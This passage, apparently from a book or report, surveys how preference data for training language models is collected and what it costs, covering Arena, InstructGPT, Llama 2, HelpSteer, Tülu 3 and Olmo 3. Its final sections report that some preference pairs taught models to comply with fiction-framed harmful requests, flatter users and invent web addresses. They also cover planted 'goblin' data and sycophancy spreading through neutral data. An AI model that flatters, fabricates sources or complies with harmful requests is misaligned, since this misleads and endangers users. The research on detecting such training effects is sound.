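Arena became a company in April 2025 and began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers that September. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, up from $30 million in December. Customers pay for what they use, so the figure is a projection from recent sales, not a total of yearly subscriptions. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that sell human labelling, such as Surge and Scale AI.

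Arena now builds its product from the votes it could once give away. Publishing more of them would help rivals and give customers less reason to pay, but some openness also supports trust in the ranking, so releases may well continue on a small scale. Researchers have no similar alternative. According to The Next Web, the only other start-up of this type, Yupp, closed in March 2026 after raising $33 million.

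### Whose preferences the data records

Arena's public log identifies voters only by a code derived from their network address, so nobody can use it to check whether, for example, older people vote differently from students. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers.

PRISM, the source of the South African example, records this information. Participants in 75 countries each completed a survey about their background and values, then talked to the models and scored the answers, so researchers can link every score to a profile. The models ranked differently depending on which region's participants the researchers counted. The participants were paid, and their conversations were all in English.

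Meta's Community Alignment dataset (2025) has almost 200,000 comparisons, many in languages other than English, from more than 3,000 paid annotators in the United States, Brazil, France, Italy and India. Before collecting it, Meta's researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. Two ordinary model answers can therefore be too similar to show what people prefer. If both answers to a question about family duties take the same liberal view, someone with traditional views has no way to express a preference for the other view. The researchers therefore prompted a model to write a set of different answers for people to choose from.

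Training can erase disagreement even when it is recorded in the data. Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. An accurate Bradley–Terry reward model scores A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If β is 0.1 and the reference model is equally likely to give either answer, RLHF that optimizes its objective perfectly produces a model that gives A about 58 times as often as B. *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, by Lambert, lists whether such disagreement is noise or signal among the field's open questions. Disagreement on a factual question may be mostly noise, but a fair dataset should often preserve disagreement about values.

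### Old answers, missing languages and expert questions

Free comparisons become less useful as the answers in them become outdated. OpenAssistant's newest messages date from November 2023, and the Arena sets described above compare models from 2025 or earlier, so a strong current model may learn little from them. The prompts stay useful for longer. A team can have its own model write new answers to these questions from real people, then pay people or use a language model to judge the answers.

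Language coverage is a more persistent gap. In January 2024, 77 percent of Arena's conversations were in English and 5 percent in Chinese. No other language reached 2 percent, so German and Japanese each had fewer than 5,000 of the 240,000 votes. Volunteers can fill such a gap when somebody with an audience asks them to, as happened with OpenAssistant's Spanish data. Without such a request, a language can end up with as little data as Korean, which has 24 messages in OpenAssistant. Community Alignment got better coverage of Hindi and Portuguese by paying people.

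Unpaid contributors also choose their own subjects. Chiang and colleagues sorted Arena's prompts into 600 topics, and the largest made up only 1 percent. That variety suits a general assistant, but the clinic that wants earlier referrals would find few relevant prompts there, and still fewer votes from anyone qualified to judge the answers. It could ask its own patients to choose between two answers, but they can only say which was clearer or kinder, not whether it sent them to a nurse soon enough.

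## InstructGPT, Llama 2 and HelpSteer: comparisons bought from paid annotators

Volunteers and users choose their own subjects, so a developer who needs judgments on a particular kind of question usually has to pay for them. Paying also lets the developer decide who judges and by what criteria. According to Lambert's chapter, professional workforces produce the data behind the most popular models. Companies rarely describe this work in detail, but OpenAI did in 2022 and Meta did in 2023. NVIDIA has published whole datasets along with its method.

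### InstructGPT's forty contractors

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a company that supplies annotators. Applicants flagged text that might upset people, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI generally chose applicants who agreed with its researchers on at least 75 percent of the flagging and ranking and whose replies scored an average of 6 out of 7. It wanted a varied team but could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it also asked applicants which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge.

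The labellers wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers to 33,207 prompts for the reward model's training set. Four-fifths of the ranked prompts came from OpenAI's customers. For each of these 33,207 prompts, a labeller scored four to nine answers from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, and ranked the answers. Ranking *K* answers yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The training set therefore had roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI dropped the ties.

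That total overstates how much judgment OpenAI bought, because the 36 comparisons from one ranking involve only nine answers. The number of prompts is a better guide to the amount of human work. When the team shuffled all the comparisons together, each answer appeared many times, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. The team fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

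To save money, OpenAI collected only one person's label for most comparisons. The reward model might therefore have learned the labellers' personal quirks. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the groups used in training. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to the other labellers too, although all the labellers had passed the same screening. A separate set of labellers who had not been screened preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened labellers.

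### What OpenAI told its labellers

Labellers need a rule for choosing between a more useful answer and a more accurate one. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but usually to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers cared more about truthfulness and harmlessness, but training for them would have required hard decisions about when a model should refuse, and they left those decisions for later.

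When the criteria conflicted, the evaluation instructions let labellers prefer a much more helpful answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, labellers asked themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. Smaller rules warned against rambling answers and against assuming that "football" meant the American game.

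Such instructions can affect the model in unintended ways. OpenAI told labellers to reward humility about uncertain matters, and InstructGPT became evasive even when the answer was obvious. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that the result could not be predicted accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned to favour hedging.

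Buyers and vendors normally keep these documents private. OpenAI published its full instructions and later deleted them, but Lambert recovered a copy and put it on his book's website. Anyone writing instructions for a new project can start from that copy, though the clinic would still have to decide, for example, how much worse a late referral is than an unnecessary one.

### Llama 2's fourteen weekly batches

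Meta bought human judgments on a much larger scale. *Llama 2* (2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, which arrived in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356. If each comparison took five minutes, the last batch would have required about 520 people working full time for a week.

Candidates for annotation work took four tests: a 50-minute language exam, a set of 42 questions partly about sensitive topics, a writing exercise with at least six replies, and a test in which they graded and ranked answers to 31 questions. In the last of these, they had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26 questions.

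For Llama 2, an annotator wrote a prompt, picked one of two answers from different versions of the model, and recorded whether that answer was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Meta collected one pair at a time, instead of long rankings like OpenAI's, to get the widest variety of prompts. It collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each.

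Meta stopped buying demonstrations after 27,540. In a check of 180 examples, the SFT model's answers were often as good as those the annotators had written, so the team decided it could put more annotation effort into comparisons.

Meta's tests suggest that public comparisons would have been a poor substitute. On held-out comparisons of how helpful Llama 2's answers were, Meta's own reward model agreed with the annotators 63.2 percent of the time, GPT-4 58.6 percent, and OpenAssistant's reward model 53.8 percent, only a little better than guessing. OpenAssistant's model was not inaccurate in general, since it scored 67.7 percent on Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons. Its lower score on Meta's comparisons may be partly due to its small size and to the guidelines Meta's annotators had learned. Meta's reward model was still becoming more accurate with more data when the collection ended.

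Three months after Meta used a million comparisons to train Llama 2, Zephyr showed that developers could train a good chat model without buying any. But Meta was trying to build a leading model of its own and had less to gain from copying someone else's preferences.

Later Llama papers were less informative. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set their models' values, describes how Meta used the Llama 2 comparisons but finds no such information in the later papers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2*, the paper on one of NVIDIA's datasets, that Meta reported 10 million samples for Llama 3's SFT and preference training together but gave no further details.

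### Why comparisons go stale

Meta collected its comparisons in stages because every round of training changed the model's answers. Suppose an early batch contains many pairs like the one about the South African president, in which one answer has the wrong name. After a round of training, the model nearly always gets the name right. Its answers now differ in subtler ways, such as length or whether they include a caveat. The reward model was trained on few comparisons of that kind, so its scores become less reliable just as the next round of training depends on them.

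*Llama 2* warns that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly for this reason. Meta therefore collected comparisons of the latest model's answers before each new round of training. It trained five successive versions with RLHF. Annotators also compared the new version's answers with the previous version's, so the same judgments showed whether the model had improved.

As the model improved, the judgments became harder to make and less informative. The share of pairs in which annotators found the chosen answer only negligibly better, or were unsure, rose sharply over the 14 batches. Meta's reward model agreed with annotators on only 54.7 percent of these pairs, compared with 80.7 percent of those they had marked "significantly better". The average conversation also nearly doubled in length, from 547 tokens to 1,008, so annotators had more to read for each comparison.

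Old comparisons keep some value. Meta used public ones to start training its reward models while it waited for its own. It kept using them afterwards because it saw no harm from them and they might help the reward models cope with unfamiliar answers. But a company that wants to keep improving a model with human comparisons has to budget for new ones repeatedly.

### How a contract works

Lambert, who bought human data while working at Hugging Face, estimates in his 2026 lecture that a typical contract with several batches costs about $500,000 in total. His chapter calls that a smaller contract. This is one buyer's estimate, and prices differ widely between subjects and vendors.

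In Lambert's example, the vendor delivers a batch each week for six weeks. The buyer and the vendor use the early batches to narrow down what they want and how to ask for it, and the buyer throws much of this data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the comparisons should be visibly improving the model. If all six batches cost the same and the buyer discarded the first two, about $167,000 of the $500,000 would be spent working out what to ask for.

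A new team may still be struggling with its training software when the last batches of comparisons arrive, and by then it may be paying people to compare answers from a model it has no confidence in. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model, and that few organisations have the people and experience to make full use of such data.

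A small buyer may get poor service even if it can pay, because vendors can organise only a limited number of annotators and favour customers with large budgets or famous names. Buyers need to book annotators for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, and cannot simply postpone the work if their own schedule slips. Some vendors have failed to deliver what they promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

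Contracts also often forbid the buyer to publish the data, sometimes in the small print. A university group that wants others to be able to repeat its work has to negotiate the right to publish before it signs. These terms help to explain why, as Lambert says in his lecture, "very few open models" come with fully open human preference data and the method behind it. His chapter says there are none, but the lecture seems more accurate, since in it he names the HelpSteer datasets behind NVIDIA's open Nemotron models as the best examples.

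### What 10,000 comparisons would cost

A researcher who wants to hire annotators directly can estimate the wages from four numbers:

$$\text{wages} = \text{comparisons} \times \text{labels per comparison} \times \frac{\text{minutes per label}}{60} \times \text{hourly pay}$$

The table applies this to 10,000 comparisons, using assumed hourly rates. Five minutes is the upper end of the time the Berkeley students spent on each pair when they checked Arena's votes.

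| Kind of judgment | Minutes | Hourly pay | Labels per comparison | Hours of work | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick choice by a general annotator | 2 | $15 | 1 | 333 | $5,000 |
| Careful choice by a general annotator | 5 | $25 | 1 | 833 | $20,800 |
| Careful choices by three general annotators | 5 | $25 | 3 | 2,500 | $62,500 |
| Choices by three specialists, with written reasons | 15 | $60 | 3 | 7,500 | $450,000 |

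The most expensive version costs 90 times as much as the cheapest for the same number of comparisons, so a price per comparison is hard to interpret without a description of the work. The cheapest version may also be poor value, since judgments made without guidance or search tools hardly improved the reward model in the Skywork experiments.

These sums cover only the annotators' wages, not the vendor's margin, recruitment and screening, training, quality checks, payroll taxes or any ethics review. The researcher also has to write the instructions, find prompts and generate the answers. If half of the labels are unusable, getting the intended number costs $125,000 instead of $62,500. If the model then changes a great deal, the team may have to buy another set.

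By the earlier estimates for an 8-billion-weight model, three passes of DPO through the 10,000 comparisons would add less than $10 to the bill.

### HelpSteer2: ten thousand careful pairs

NVIDIA released HelpSteer2 in 2024 and showed that a small, carefully made dataset can be effective. The dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each, and its CC-BY-4.0 licence allows any use, including commercial, as long as the user gives credit.

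To keep the licence that open, Wang and colleagues had to avoid text from ChatGPT. They took most of their prompts from ShareGPT, but removed ChatGPT's replies and used an NVIDIA model to write replacements. The answers that annotators judged came mainly from other NVIDIA models, with some from the open-weight model Mixtral and some from people.

Scale AI supplied about 1,000 annotators in the United States. At least three of them rated each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and wordiness. If their helpfulness ratings were more than two points apart, two more people rated the answer. NVIDIA kept the three ratings closest to each other, and at least two reviewers at Scale AI checked every annotation. Wang and colleagues and Scale AI threw out about half of all annotations.

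They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large differences more heavily than small ones. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. For helpfulness, it started at 0.465. It rose to 0.706 after they clarified the instructions, dropped unreliable annotators and kept only the ratings closest to each other, and to 0.791 after they removed the answers on which annotators still disagreed widely.

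Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-weight Llama 3 base model on several datasets and measured how often each trained version picked the better answer on RewardBench. The version trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 percent, compared with 79.1 percent for OpenAssistant's data and 73.9 percent for HH-RLHF, which has about 166,000 comparisons. NVIDIA's first HelpSteer dataset, from 2023, used a single annotator per answer and led to a score of 66.1 percent.

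The figures show that a team can get a good reward model from far fewer comparisons than Meta bought, at least if it starts from a capable base model. They don't show how much careful labelling contributed, because HelpSteer2 also had answers from stronger models, and Wang and colleagues attribute some of the result to their training method, which predicts ratings for the five qualities instead of simple choices.

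The ratings also show how the annotators' task changed as models improved. Answers in the 2023 dataset averaged 3.3 out of 4 for coherence, and those in HelpSteer2 averaged 3.6. With so few muddled answers left, coherence became a weaker predictor of which answers people found helpful, and correctness became a stronger one. Checking whether a fluent answer is true takes longer than spotting a muddled one, and it often requires knowledge of the subject.

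### HelpSteer3-Preference: specialists in 77 countries

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, again released under CC-BY-4.0. About 46 percent are on general subjects, 22 percent on code, 20 percent in languages other than English and 12 percent on science and mathematics. Annotators for the science questions needed a relevant degree, and those for code needed experience as software engineers. As of 2026, Lambert still names the HelpSteer series as the source of the largest recent releases of human comparisons.

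NVIDIA had three to five people judge each comparison on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Under its guidelines, they also had to rate each answer separately, justify each helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words, and add a short reason for the preference. Each annotator therefore had to write at least 110 words per pair, so the 15 minutes allowed in the last row of the cost table is plausible. Annotators could search the internet but not use a language model.

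The team then kept the three judgments that agreed most. Suppose five people give −2, −1, 1, 2 and 2. The closest three are 1, 2 and 2, and their average rounds to 2, so the dataset records the second answer as better, although two of the five people preferred the first. The dataset's kappa of 0.890 therefore covers only the judgments that were kept, and raw agreement was probably lower. OpenAI's 73 percent is a different kind of measure and came from labels that were not filtered this way. Such filtering removes careless work but also genuine disagreement, which may matter for questions about values.

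The choice of vendor may also have affected the labels. Scale AI's annotators, who handled the English and code questions, often gave clear judgments. Translated's annotators, who handled the other languages, more often called one answer only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suspect that the two groups were trained differently, but note that the prompts in other languages may have been easier. Meta had noticed that training on demonstrations from different vendors could produce markedly different models.

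The 13 languages other than English include Chinese, with about 2,400 comparisons, and Korean, with about 840, but not Arabic or Hindi. OpenAssistant barely covered Korean.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on parts of the data, starting from Llama 3.3 70B, and tested how well they picked the better answer on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They chose these newer, harder tests over RewardBench, where the best models already scored above 95 percent and could sometimes use formatting to tell the answers apart. Their best RM-Bench score was 82.4 percent, from a model trained only on the non-English comparisons. Their best JudgeBench score was 73.7 percent, from a model trained only on the English and code comparisons. The best scores in the papers that introduced the tests were 70.1 percent on RM-Bench and 64.3 percent on JudgeBench.

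Much of that improvement did not depend on the new comparisons. When the team trained the same starting model on 9,125 comparisons from HelpSteer2, it scored 77.3 and 68.6 percent. Training on all the new comparisons, more than four times as much data, raised the scores only to 78.5 and 68.9 percent. Training on a well-chosen part of the new data produced larger gains.

The team then used three reward models to train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct with the RLOO algorithm and tested the results on Arena Hard.

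| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Arena Hard after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | Not applicable | Not applicable | 62.4 |
| Other languages only | 82.4 | 69.4 | 69.8 |
| English and code | 79.9 | 73.7 | 87.0 |
| NVIDIA's previous reward model | 70.7 | 66.9 | 80.7 |

The reward model with the highest RM-Bench score produced the weakest chat model of the three. Ivison and colleagues had also found such a mismatch. Answer length may partly explain it. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, the English reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 84.6 to 59.8 percent, while the accuracy of the reward model trained on other languages fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 percent. Training with the English reward model may therefore have encouraged longer answers, which Arena Hard's judge may also have scored higher.

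HelpSteer3-Preference is free, but it has limits that a private buyer paying for its own comparisons could avoid. Its answers come from models that were popular in August 2024, so they are dated, like Arena's. The annotators also skipped requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the clinic would find almost nothing in it about referrals.

The clinic could still borrow the method. Having three nurses judge each of the thousand pairs, instead of one, would raise the earlier estimate from $1,500 to $4,500. Because the clinic already employs nurses, it wouldn't need a vendor or a vendor's permission to publish the result, though it would have to protect patients' privacy. It could use the format for ratings and reasons in NVIDIA's guidelines, but the nurses would have to agree on which symptoms call for an early referral.

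## Tülu 3 and Olmo 3: a full open recipe from a research institute

The Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI, or Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, has published two complete post-training recipes in which language models supplied the comparisons, whereas NVIDIA hired thousands of annotators to make HelpSteer3-Preference. Ai2 has more money and computing power than a university department but far less than OpenAI or Google. Its work is therefore a good indication of how far an organization outside the largest AI companies can get with comparisons that cost little or nothing to label.

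### How Ai2 made comparisons for Tülu 3

Ai2 released Tülu 3 in November 2024, starting from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. In a podcast episode from the day of the release, The Cognitive Revolution's *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM Post-Training*, the host said the aim was to match Meta's own post-training of the same models. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) counts Tülu 3 among the open recipes that established the sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

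Ai2 built the comparisons with an enlarged version of the UltraFeedback method. It gathered 271,000 prompts covering many skills. Tülu's SFT model and strong open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, answered them. The SFT model's answers made part of the data on-policy. GPT-4o rated the answers, and Ai2 paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a lower-rated one.

Ai2 then ran DPO with one change to the loss. In the usual form, each answer's implicit reward is a sum over its tokens, so length affects it. If training raises the log-probability of every token by 0.01, a 600-token answer gains 6 and a 200-token answer gains only 2. Ai2 divided each sum by the answer's length:

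$$\beta\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Both answers now gain 0.01 per token, and the model has less reason to favour long answers.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of GPT-4o's ratings at about $10,000, or roughly four cents a prompt. The same number of quick human choices would cost about $135,000 at the 50 cents each assumed earlier. DPO on these comparisons raised the 8-billion-weight model's average over 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.0. Its score on competition mathematics rose from 31.2 to 42.6, and its AlpacaEval 2 score from 12.2 to 32.8.

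### Learning from the difference between two weak answers

Tülu 3 depended on models much stronger than the one Ai2 was training, both to write answers and to rate them. Geng and colleagues at the University of Washington and Ai2 tested whether DPO needs stronger models for either task. Their delta learning hypothesis is that a model can improve by training on answers no better than its own, as long as the preferred answer is better than the rejected one in some useful way.

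The team first tested it by counting the bold section headings in a model's answers. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct used an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered that to 4.4, as one would expect from imitation. The team then used DPO to make the model prefer answers with three headings to answers with two. This taught the model to add headings, but the data set no limit on how many, and it produced 81.1 per answer, turning nearly every word into a heading. When the preference was reversed, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it hardly changed.

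The results for general quality were similar, though the effects were much smaller. The team removed from UltraFeedback every answer from a model about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger. SFT on the remaining preferred answers lowered the average score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same answers, each paired with its worse alternative, raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

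For the main experiment, Geng and colleagues kept Tülu 3's prompts and its 8-billion-weight SFT model but replaced all the answers. A small model wrote every preferred answer and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one, so nobody had to rate them. Generating the best of these datasets took about 6 percent of the computation needed for Tülu 3's answers.

| Comparisons used for DPO | Average score of the model that wrote the preferred answers | Average score of the trained model |
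|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | Not applicable | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B preferred to 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B preferred to 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B preferred to 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's, rated by GPT-4o | Mostly much stronger models | 63.0 |

Data from the best pair of small models did as well as the original data. It also matched Ai2's judged comparisons on another starting model, OLMo 2 7B, averaging 55.0 against 54.8.

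Geng and colleagues then had GPT-4o relabel the Qwen pairs. Its labels matched the size rule 80.5 percent of the time, and training on them gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from size alone. This is direct evidence that careful judgment of each pair is unnecessary, at least for skills that grow with a model's size.

### Why a weak teacher can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier that sorts points into two groups. Each classifier is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its accuracy depends on the angle between its arrow and the correct one. Write α for the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for a perfect classifier. The student has α<sub>0</sub>, the better teacher α<sub>c</sub> and the worse teacher α<sub>r</sub>. Training towards the better teacher's labels and away from the worse teacher's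 moves the student along the difference between their arrows. The student improves if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \text{noise}$$

where the noise measures how far the teachers' remaining errors reinforce the student's own. The left side is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, even if the student is better than both. With many dimensions, the teachers' errors usually have little to do with the student's, so the noise tends to be small.

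The second factor shrinks as the student gets better, from 0.36 when α<sub>0</sub> is 0.8 to about 0.10 when α<sub>0</sub> is 0.95, so a strong student has less to gain from the same two teachers. The proof covers only this simple classifier, so its guarantee doesn't extend to language models.

The team built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models. Results improved as the gap in quality widened to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. But training the student to prefer the 72-billion-weight model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-weight model made it worse than before. Both answers in these pairs were much better than the student's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both, so it may have removed good behaviour.

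Pan and colleagues had found that improving the preferred answers matters far more than worsening the rejected ones, which seems to contradict delta learning. The results may still be compatible. Geng and colleagues also found that better preferred answers helped, until these reached the student's level. Pan and colleagues may have begun with poorer preferred answers, and with gaps between preferred and rejected answers that were already wide enough.

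### Olmo 3

Ai2 used delta learning on a larger scale in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), released that November. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose developers also publish the data and code. Olmo 3 is fully open, and Ai2 trained it from scratch instead of starting from Meta's base model. It has 7 or 32 billion weights, depending on the size. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly.

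The team turned to delta learning because Tülu 3's method needs answers from many different models, and few models with public reasoning were available at the time. For the Think version, the team used Qwen3 32B to generate all the preferred answers and Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth of the weights, to generate all the rejected ones.

On an early 7-billion-weight model, further SFT on the preferred answers lowered the average over ten tests from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO, which paired those answers with weak ones, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that imitation failed because the preferred answers were worse than the examples the model had already learned from. Still, Qwen3 32B, which wrote the preferred answers, was not a weak teacher, since it averaged 83.2 on the same tests. The experiment confirms that learning from the contrast between answers can help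 even when imitating the preferred ones does harm, but it doesn't test whether answers from two weak models would have been enough.

In another comparison, 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning after SFT gave an average score of 71.9, while DPO alone gave 72.7 and DPO followed by reinforcement learning gave 74.1. These are single runs, and the differences are small. This is an unusual use of preference training, since most of the ten tests measure reasoning, knowledge and coding rather than what people like.

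For the Instruct version, Ai2 also wanted comparisons rated by a judge model. It replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used newer models to write the answers, but the resulting data did worse than the old set. Ai2 attributes this to nearly all the answers being good, which left little to learn from the differences between them. It fixed the problem by always including answers from weak models and using the worst answer, instead of a random one, as the rejected answer in each comparison.

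The final Instruct set has about 260,000 comparisons, some labelled by model size and some by GPT-4.1, because combining the two worked better than using size labels alone. The larger model's answers tended to be longer, so for ordinary chat and longer conversations the team kept only pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. DPO raised the 32-billion-weight Instruct model's score from 42.2 to 69.7 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 74.4 to 86.6 on the MATH test.

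### What Olmo 3 took

The paper has 67 authors, including 30 core contributors. Training the 32-billion-weight Think model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Post-training took about nine of those days. The $2.75 million excludes salaries and most of the research, since the team developed its methods on models of 7 billion weights or fewer.

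The paper gives enough detail to estimate the cost of some of the stages at the same price.

| Stage of the 32-billion-weight Think model | GPUs | Time | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, with four learning rates tried at once | 1,024 | 36 hours | $74,000 |
| DPO, one job | 64 | At most 18 hours | At most $2,300 |
| Extra reinforcement learning for version 3.1 | 224 | 21 days | $226,000 |

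The extra reinforcement learning cost about a hundred times as much as one DPO job. Most of the time went into generating answers, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. In one typical run, each training step took about 1,000 seconds, of which updating the weights took 125.

The extra three weeks raised the score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 72.5 to 78.1, and the score on a test of following precise instructions from 47.6 to 68.1. But chat performance fell. On AlpacaEval 2, the model scored 69.1 after SFT and 78.6 after DPO, then dropped to 74.2 after the first round of reinforcement learning and 69.1 after the second, losing all it had gained from DPO. A team that wants both kinds of improvement has to keep checking chat performance during reinforcement learning.

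At its release, Olmo 3.1 Think was the best fully open reasoning model of its size. It beat Qwen3 32B in competition mathematics but scored lower in chat, graduate-level science and most coding tests. Its scores were still rising when Ai2 stopped the training run for lack of computing power. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, lists a successor called Olmo Hybrid from March 2026.

### When a model's size is a poor label

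With only two models writing the answers, a student may learn to tell the two writers apart instead of learning what makes an answer good. He and colleagues had seen something similar when every rejected answer came from the model in training. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how strong the temptation is. Suppose the larger model uses some feature of style, such as bullet points, in a share *p*<sub>large</sub> of its answers, and the smaller model in a share *p*<sub>small</sub>. Someone who looks only at that feature can guess the preferred answer with accuracy

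$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_{\text{large}} - p_{\text{small}}\rvert$$

With shares of 80 and 20 percent, the guess is right 80 percent of the time. More prompts don't help, because the same two models produce the same difference each time. Drawing the answers from a mixed pool of models, as UltraFeedback does, removes much of the clue.

Curci and colleagues took Ai2's judged comparisons for OLMo 2 1B, kept the prompts and regenerated the answers with pairs of models from the same family. Training on the original data raised the average score on four tests by 4.80 points, while training on the new datasets lowered it by 0.14 on average across the pairs. In the data from two Gemma models, the preferred answer was longer 87 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent in the judged data. The data from pairs of OLMo models had no such length bias, but preferred and rejected answers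 differed in formatting. On arithmetic questions, a simple classifier given only features such as bold type ranked a preferred answer above a rejected one 83 percent of the time.

The team then drew answers from nine models, ranked roughly by their benchmark scores, still without a judge. Three of the four students they tried did better than with a single pair. For Gemma 2 2B, the average gain rose from 0.82 to 2.00 points, well below the gain from judged data.

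These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who gained 5 points on OLMo 2 7B from a single pair of models. The two studies used students of different sizes and different teacher models, and neither team has shown which difference matters. This suggests that size labels can work very well but need testing each time. Where the labels failed, the remedy was more variety and a model judge, which cost thousands of dollars but required no hired annotators.

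Such pairs may also pass on unwanted traits unnoticed. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that comparisons on neutral subjects can spread a habit of agreeing with users, and its tests include delta-learning data.

Larger models are better at mathematics, coding and following instructions, so preferring their answers teaches those skills. But there is no reason to expect a larger model to send patients to a nurse sooner, so the clinic could not label its comparisons by model size. Geng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, another source of useful differences, which is having people lightly edit a weak model's answers. The clinic's nurse could add the missing referral to a reply, and the edited version would be preferred to the original. The nurse would then control exactly how the two answers differ.

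### Tracing a behaviour to the pairs that caused it

Because Ai2 publishes its comparisons, outsiders can examine them. In 2026, Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, examined Dolci, the Olmo 3 comparisons. Its *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a method that runs each pair through a model before training and measures which internal concepts separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones. DPO should strengthen the concepts that are more active in preferred answers, and these predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in what the model learned.

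The most serious finding was that models were more willing to answer harmful requests after DPO. Goodfire traced part of the change to training prompts that presented such requests as fiction. In one, the user describes an invented world without ethics and asks the model, as a rogue AI, to find a drug dealer. The preferred answer plays along, while the rejected one refuses. Changing how the model learned from these examples removed the loss of safety and kept most of the general improvement.

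An average score can hide such a problem. In Ai2's own tests, DPO slightly raised the safety score of the 7-billion-weight Instruct model, from 89.5 to 89.9. But *Where do LLM values come from*, an independent study of the same model at each stage of training, found that SFT made it safer and DPO made it less safe.

Goodfire also found effects that people would be unlikely to think of testing for. One group of prompts asks for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. The preferred answers describe the scene in detail and the rejected ones are refusals, and after training the model readily wrote such stories. Other pairs trained the model to flatter users who proposed nonsensical physics, or to give authoritative-looking web addresses that did not exist.

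To check the method, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to some of the answers in the training data. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its replies, and the method found the planted data and removed the effect. It could only reduce the false web addresses and the flattery. Goodfire sells the tool, so it may have chosen favourable examples, but anyone can download the same data and examine it.

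Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution* describes earlier work on OLMo 2 7B, in which removing the flagged comparisons reduced compliance with certain harmful requests by 63 percent. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those comparisons reduced it by 78 percent. Yeh and Li had found swapping riskier than removal, but the labels here seem to have been consistently wrong.

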